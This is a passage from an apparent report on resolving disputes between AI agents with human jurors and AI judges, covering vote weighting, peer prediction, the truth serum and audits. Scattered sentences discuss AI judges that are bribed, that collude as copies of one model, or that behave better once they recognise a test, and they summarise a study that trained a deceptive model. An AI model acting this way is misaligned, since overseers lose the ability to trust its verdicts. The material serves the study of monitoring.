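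Many disputes are also easy. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past votes and found that 54% ended in a ruling that the proposal had come too early, 25% in "Yes", 19% in "No" and 2% in "Unknown". It is usually simple to check whether a deadline has passed or an event has happened yet. But voters accepted the proposal on Ukraine's minerals even though it was also premature.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, compared UMA's rulings with those of AI models on 259 disputed markets. They let each model search the web, asked it about each market three times, and used its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%.

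These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. They could also be too high, because a model could have read the result in an article published after the vote. The researchers relied on a prompt to restrict the models to earlier information.

Some disputes have no clear right answer to check a verdict against. Wen and colleagues describe a market with over $200 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that some traders called a suit and others did not, and the voters chose "No". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities.

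Jurors paid for voting with the majority may converge on the platform's stated position. In June 2026, UMA voters decided whether a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy counted if the public learned of it only after the deadline. Polymarket had added a note that late confirmation did not qualify, and the voters ruled "No". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who argued that voters had to ratify the note even if they found the result ridiculous.

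On an agent platform, then, a clarification published during a dispute may decide the case. A platform with an interest in the verdict could use one to influence independent jurors without paying them. It would be safer to settle the rules and their interpretation before anyone complains.

### Internet Court

On 10 July 2026, a group of 27 companies launched Internet Court, the AI jury service, as an open standard for disputes between AI agents. The GenLayer Foundation leads the group, whose members include the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. The standard connects existing systems for identifying agents, negotiating deals, holding payments and resolving disputes, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a business link to a company it covers.

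GenLayer's part of the standard is a network of AI validators, programs that use several large language models to reach a joint verdict. They can interpret agreements written in ordinary language, which normal blockchain programs can't. The standard also includes Kleros and UMA, so the human voters described above could end up deciding some agents' disputes.

These claims describe the design. The launch coverage gives no error rate, number of completed cases or comparison with human verdicts. It also doesn't explain how the validators choose who drafts a ruling, how many of them vote or how an appeal changes the panel. Le (2026) reports in *27 Institutions Back Internet Court for AI-Agent Disputes* that GenLayer had not confirmed whether rulings would be binding or could release money from escrow automatically.

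AI validators could solve the problem of jurors who don't read the evidence. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a claim costs up to about $0.20 with an AI agent, compared with $1 to $4 with a person. At that price, an operator could afford to have a model read the whole log of a small dispute, though the model might misread it.

Matching rewards would create a new problem if Internet Court used them for validator operators. Suppose most validators run the same model, and a rival model reaches a different verdict in 20% of cases. If operators earned $10 for matching the majority and lost $20 for differing from it, an operator who chose the rival model would earn $6 less per case on average, even if that model were always right. Operators would have a reason to switch to the most popular model, and the panel would lose whatever independence its different models had given it.

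Bribes could also work better on automated jurors than on people. The operator controls what a validator submits, whatever its model concludes, and could program it to accept any offer that raises expected income, including every P + epsilon bribe.

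## Weighting votes and rewarding honesty when the truth is unknown

Jurors who earn money by matching the majority have a reason to hide what they know. A simple majority vote also wastes information, because it gives the best judge no more influence than the worst. A platform that doesn't know the right verdicts can still estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of votes, or pay judges for something other than agreement with the majority. These methods depend on assumptions that often don't hold for AI judges, so the platform also needs some cases with known answers.

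### How votes reveal accuracy

Accurate judges agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones, as long as their errors are independent. If two judges are right with probabilities a and b, on guilty and innocent cases alike, then:

2 × (share of cases on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, and the agreement rates of those pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. In the earlier panel, judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C are each right 60% of the time. A agrees with B and with C on 58% of cases each, while B and C agree on 52%. Someone who knew only these agreement rates could narrow the accuracies to two solutions, the correct one and one in which A is right 10% of the time and B and C are each right 40%. To choose between them, the platform has to assume that its judges are right more often than wrong.

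The Dawid–Skene procedure, which two statisticians published in 1979, works for any number of judges. The full version estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, but a version with one accuracy per judge shows the steps:

1. Treat the majority verdict in each case as the right answer.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy from how often they match those answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of guilt in each case, giving accurate judges more weight.
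4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose A, B and C vote on 100 cases, half of them violations. They all agree on 34, and the other two outvote A on 18, B on 24 and C on 24. A is in the majority 82 times, and B and C 76 times each. If we use these rates as estimates of accuracy, the odds that A is right when outvoted are (0.82/0.18) ÷ (0.76/0.24)², or about 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%. The majority vote treated A as wrong in all 18 of those cases, but the next round gives A 31% of the credit for them, which changes the accuracy estimates.

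| Round | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best rule for independent judges weights each vote by log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the judge's accuracy. If judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C are each right 60% of the time, A's weight is 2.20 and the others' are 0.41 each, so A always outvotes them. The weighted panel is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

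### When a shared error looks like competence

Now suppose that B and C run on similar models. Each is still right 60% of the time, but the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.375, slightly below the average that Kohli measured among nine AI judges. B and C now agree on 70% of cases instead of 52%. Because the Dawid–Skene procedure assumes independent errors, it treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. It estimates that B and C are each right 82% of the time and A only 63%. The panel's verdicts are right 72% of the time, although A alone would be right 90%.

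If B and C always voted alike, the first round would rate them 100% accurate and A 58%, and no later round would change that.

Weighting votes has brought modest gains with real models. In Kohli's tests, it closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four language models from their answers alone and weighted their votes accordingly. This beat a simple majority by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three tasks. On 13,886 multiple-choice questions where at least two of the models picked the same wrong option, it raised accuracy from 17% to 25%.

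### Modelling the overlap between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, presented a remedy at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. An Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, includes a term for every pair of judges as well as one for every judge:

log-odds of guilt = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

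Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes to convict and 0 otherwise. The weight aⱼ measures how strongly that judge's vote indicates guilt, and bⱼₖ adjusts for the pair j and k. If B and C often convict innocent agents together, their pair term is negative, and their two votes count for less than the sum of their individual weights. If every pair's tendency to vote together is the same in guilty and innocent cases, all the pair terms are zero, and the verdict is an ordinary weighted vote with weights that account for that tendency.

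Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ten AI judges on three tasks: whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. They fitted the models to 1,000 to 3,000 items per task without using the correct answers.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising, same pair terms for both answers | Ising, different pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
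| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains of 6 to 10 points over independent weighting are much larger than Kohli's results suggest. The toxicity task is fairly close to judging conduct, but none of the tasks involved an agent's record. The model also assumes that judges overlap in pairs and that the overlap stays the same from case to case, so a platform would have to refit it after updating a judge or encountering a new kind of dispute.

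Without labels, the method doesn't work for a small panel. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent frequencies, but even the simpler Ising model has ten unknowns. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether judges B and C agree because they are accurate or because they share errors.

Adding judges doesn't correct the Dawid–Skene procedure's mistake either. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge is right more than half the time, but nearly all of them sometimes miss the same violation. When the agent is innocent, a smaller majority votes to acquit. A near-unanimous acquittal is therefore evidence of guilt, but a rule that assumes judges err independently treats it as strong evidence of innocence, however large the panel.

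### When one judge's scores are corrupted

Some panels average scores instead of counting votes, and one broken judge can distort an average. Suppose three judges score an agent from 0 to 10 on safety and on following instructions. The first gives it 8 on both measures, and the second gives it 7 on both. The software can't read the third judge's answer, so it records 0 on both. The average falls to 5 on each measure.

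*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, ICML 2026 workshop) replaces the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. In this example it is 7 and 7. The geometric median is the same as the ordinary median when there is one measure. With several, it can also discount a judge whose scores look normal individually but form an odd combination.

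The method assumes that uncorrupted judges are right on average and that fewer than half of the judges are corrupted. Acharya and colleagues first assume independent errors, then extend the result to correlated judges with a weaker guarantee. They prove that a corrupted judge can shift an average by any amount, however large the panel, but can't do this to the geometric median. The proof applies only when scores have no upper or lower limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of three judges can shift the average by at most 3.3 points, and a majority vote on guilt already limits each judge to one vote.

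In one test, Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of judges' scores with random extremes. The geometric median reduced a three-judge panel's typical error by about 19%, from 1.45 to 1.18 points on a five-level scale. When no scores were corrupted, it increased errors by 0.9% in the median case and 6.4% at worst. This small increase is worth accepting where judges often malfunction. About 0.6% of answers were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model's rate was 33%.

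Two corrupted judges out of three defeat the method. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of being corrupted, that happens in 22% of cases. The method also fails when two judges share an honest mistake, because the third then looks like the corrupted one.

### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) proposed the *peer-prediction method* for paying reviewers when nobody can check their reviews. Each reviewer submits only a verdict. The platform uses it to forecast another reviewer's verdict, then pays the first reviewer according to how good the forecast was.

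Their example concerns product reviews, but its numbers can also describe verdicts. Half of the accused agents are guilty, and a judge finds nothing wrong in 85% of innocent cases and 45% of guilty ones. A judge who finds a violation should then expect the next judge to convict only 46% of the time. If judges were paid for matching the next verdict, this judge would expect to earn more by dishonestly voting to acquit.

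Under peer prediction, the platform treats a vote to convict as a forecast that the next judge has a 46% chance of convicting, and a vote to acquit as a forecast of 29%. The judge who found a violation believes the 46% forecast, so voting honestly gives the better expected score. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next judge's actual vote, an honest vote scores −0.69 on average and a false acquittal −0.75.

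The platform can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to strengthen the incentive. Miller and colleagues suggest doing this to outweigh a conflict of interest. But the difference between the two scores is small, so outweighing a $30 bribe would require payments that vary by roughly $400 depending on how the next judge votes. The platform also needs to know how often judges convict guilty and innocent agents. It could estimate these rates from past cases, but new kinds of dispute have none.

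Honest voting and always acquitting are both equilibria here. If every judge always acquits, each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A group that agreed to acquit without reading the logs would therefore score higher than an honest one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of peer prediction and adds that the method fails if a judge's private evidence is unrelated to the vote the platform scores that judge against.

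### How a minority verdict can win

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need for the platform to know these probabilities. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts how the other judges will vote. Judges earn more for accurate predictions and for verdicts that are more common than the group predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to choose the verdict. Under their *surprisingly popular* rule, the answer that gets more votes than people predicted wins, even if it is in the minority.

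Suppose the agent accused of inventing a test result has a log entry showing a genuine test run, and each juror has an 80% chance of missing it. On a panel of 25, five jurors find the entry and vote to acquit. They know it is easy to miss, so they predict that 80% of the panel will convict. The other 20 vote to convict and predict that 95% of the panel will do the same.

| | Convict | Acquit |
|---|---|---|
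| Actual votes | 80% | 20% |
| Average prediction | 92% | 8% |
| Truth-serum score for this verdict | −0.14 | +1.11 |

Acquittal is more popular than the jurors predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule clears the innocent agent, even though only five jurors voted to acquit and 20 voted to convict. The last row gives the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric average of the jurors' predictions. Under Kleros-style payments, a juror who found the entry earns $18 more by convicting, but the truth serum pays that juror more for acquitting.

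The rule works because the five jurors who found the entry know that it exists, and the others don't. About 80% of jurors convict if the entry exists, and nearly all do if it doesn't. The jurors who haven't found it can't tell which case they are in, so they predict that between 80% and 100% will convict. When the entry exists, the average prediction is therefore too high, and acquittal gets more votes than predicted.

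Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals, where many people share the same misconception, but only 14% for general knowledge.

### Small panels and coalitions

The surprisingly popular rule makes it easier for a minority to overrule the majority, even when the minority is wrong. If the agent in the example had invented the result, and two of the 25 jurors misread the log and voted to acquit, 92% would vote to convict. The jurors' average prediction of that share would be almost 94%, so the rule would clear a guilty agent. Two jurors who were friends of the agent's owner could produce the same verdict on purpose, whereas a majority vote would require 13. On a panel of three, a single vote to acquit would prevail whenever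 the average predicted share of votes to convict was above 67%.

Prelec and colleagues recognise that people might give false predictions to help one side, and suggest using the truth-serum payments to deter this. But those payments guarantee honesty only on large panels. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train a model on groups of 64 responses, notes that the size required depends on beliefs the mechanism can't observe. A platform with five or nine judges therefore can't confirm that its panel is large enough.

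All these payment schemes are vulnerable to coalitions. The proofs show that one judge can't gain by lying while the others are honest, but judges who act together can agree on a verdict and on their predictions. Copies of the same AI model might do this without communicating.

### Whether AI judges respond to payments

Paying people more for honest verdicts gives them a reason to be honest. A language model doesn't receive the money, and promised rewards didn't help debating models keep their right answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees of honesty also assume that each extra unit of payment is worth the same to the judge. The paper proposes a mechanism for yes-or-no reports that doesn't need this assumption but still requires a judge that prefers more payment to less.

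Developers can instead use the payment as a training reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested this with a score that measures how much one model's answer helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer:

score = log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

An answer that never varies doesn't help the expert, so acquitting everyone would earn nothing if the expert expected it. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again with the peer-prediction score. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and no access to the correct answers.

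The method was less reliable when many of the models were deceptive. In one test with four models, it scored the honest ones higher when only one was deceptive, but scored the deceptive ones higher when there were two or more. Using a smaller expert gave better results with two deceptive models, but mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover collusion.

The score also worked much better in science and mathematics than elsewhere. Its correlation with accuracy across subject areas was 0.66 for scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 for the rest, with almost no correlation in the humanities. The models were also answering questions rather than judging conduct, and deciding whether an agent should have asked for permission is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

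The surprisingly popular rule may suit AI judges even less. Ai and colleagues simulated four judges with accuracies from 60% to 90%. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. The rule corrects for misconceptions that most of a crowd shares, but these judges made independent errors, so it discounted votes that were useful evidence. Real AI judges do share misconceptions, which the simulation left out. Ai and colleagues also calculated the judges' predictions of each other's votes from past votes, so their result doesn't show how well models can make those predictions when asked.

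A platform can avoid part of the problem by rewarding judges for obtaining the evidence, as *PROVE* did. But it must know some of the right answers to check whether judges interpret that evidence correctly.

### Mixing known cases into the docket

A platform can directly measure how accurate judges are by giving them some cases it already knows the answers to, without telling them which ones. These *seeded cases* could be runs with planted violations or old disputes that experts have settled.

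Seeded cases quickly resolve the confusion over judges A, B and C. On 20 of them, A would get about 18 right and B and C about 12 each. A would outscore B about 98% of the time. How often B and C agreed wouldn't matter, because the platform would compare each judge with the known answer, not with the other judges.

The main risk is that seeded cases differ from real ones. Planted violations may be easier to spot, and an AI judge that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Old disputes are more realistic if the platform removes identifying details and the judges haven't seen the outcome.

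*Random audits* avoid the difference because the platform draws finished cases at random from the docket itself. An expert then decides each one again without seeing the panel's verdict. The experts' labels can also correct an estimate of how common violations are, as in Jain and colleagues' study.

Audits can also change what jurors try to predict. Miller and colleagues observe that a platform with its own information could pay judges for predicting it. Suppose that in audited cases, the juror who gains $18 by convicting an innocent agent instead earns $10 for matching the expert's verdict and loses $20 for contradicting it. The platform would have to audit 38% of cases before acquitting paid better. If a wrong verdict in an audited case cost $200, auditing 8% would be enough, but honest jurors would also lose $200 for each mistake in an audited case.

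### How many cases to audit

To estimate what share of a panel's convictions are false, the platform should audit a random sample of convictions. If q is the share it expects to find and m is the margin of error it can accept, the sample size for 95% confidence is about:

n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / m²

| Expected share of false convictions | Margin of error | Convictions to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 |
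| 10% | ±3 points | 385 |
| 5% | ±2 points | 457 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,522 |

A platform that only wants to show that fewer than 1% of convictions are wrong needs to audit 299 convictions and find no errors. The same formula gives the share of innocent agents that the panel convicts if the platform applies it to seeded cases in which the agent is innocent.

Experts' errors limit how accurately an audit can measure a panel's error rate. If experts misjudge 5% of cases, a panel whose convictions are false 1% of the time will appear to have a rate of 5.9%. Auditing more cases would only make the wrong figure more precise, so measuring rare errors requires several experts per case or evidence that a program can check.

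Random audits are an inefficient way to find missed violations. The panel in the first section's table cleared 933 runs, of which two were guilty, so an expert would have to review about 467 cleared runs for each missed violation. Planting guilty cases is much more efficient. With 139 of them, the platform could measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points.

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

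*Escalation* reserves experts' time for cases where the judges disagree. If experts had decided the 46 actions that split Shang and colleagues' five AI judges, and been right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would have risen from 79% to 93%, but the experts would have had to decide 55% of all cases. A platform could reduce that share by escalating only narrow splits, or only cases where a conviction would bring a serious penalty.

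Escalation doesn't catch errors that all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on 29 of 319 pairs, and none of those would have reached an expert. A platform should therefore audit some unanimous verdicts too. At that error rate, 32 random audits would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.
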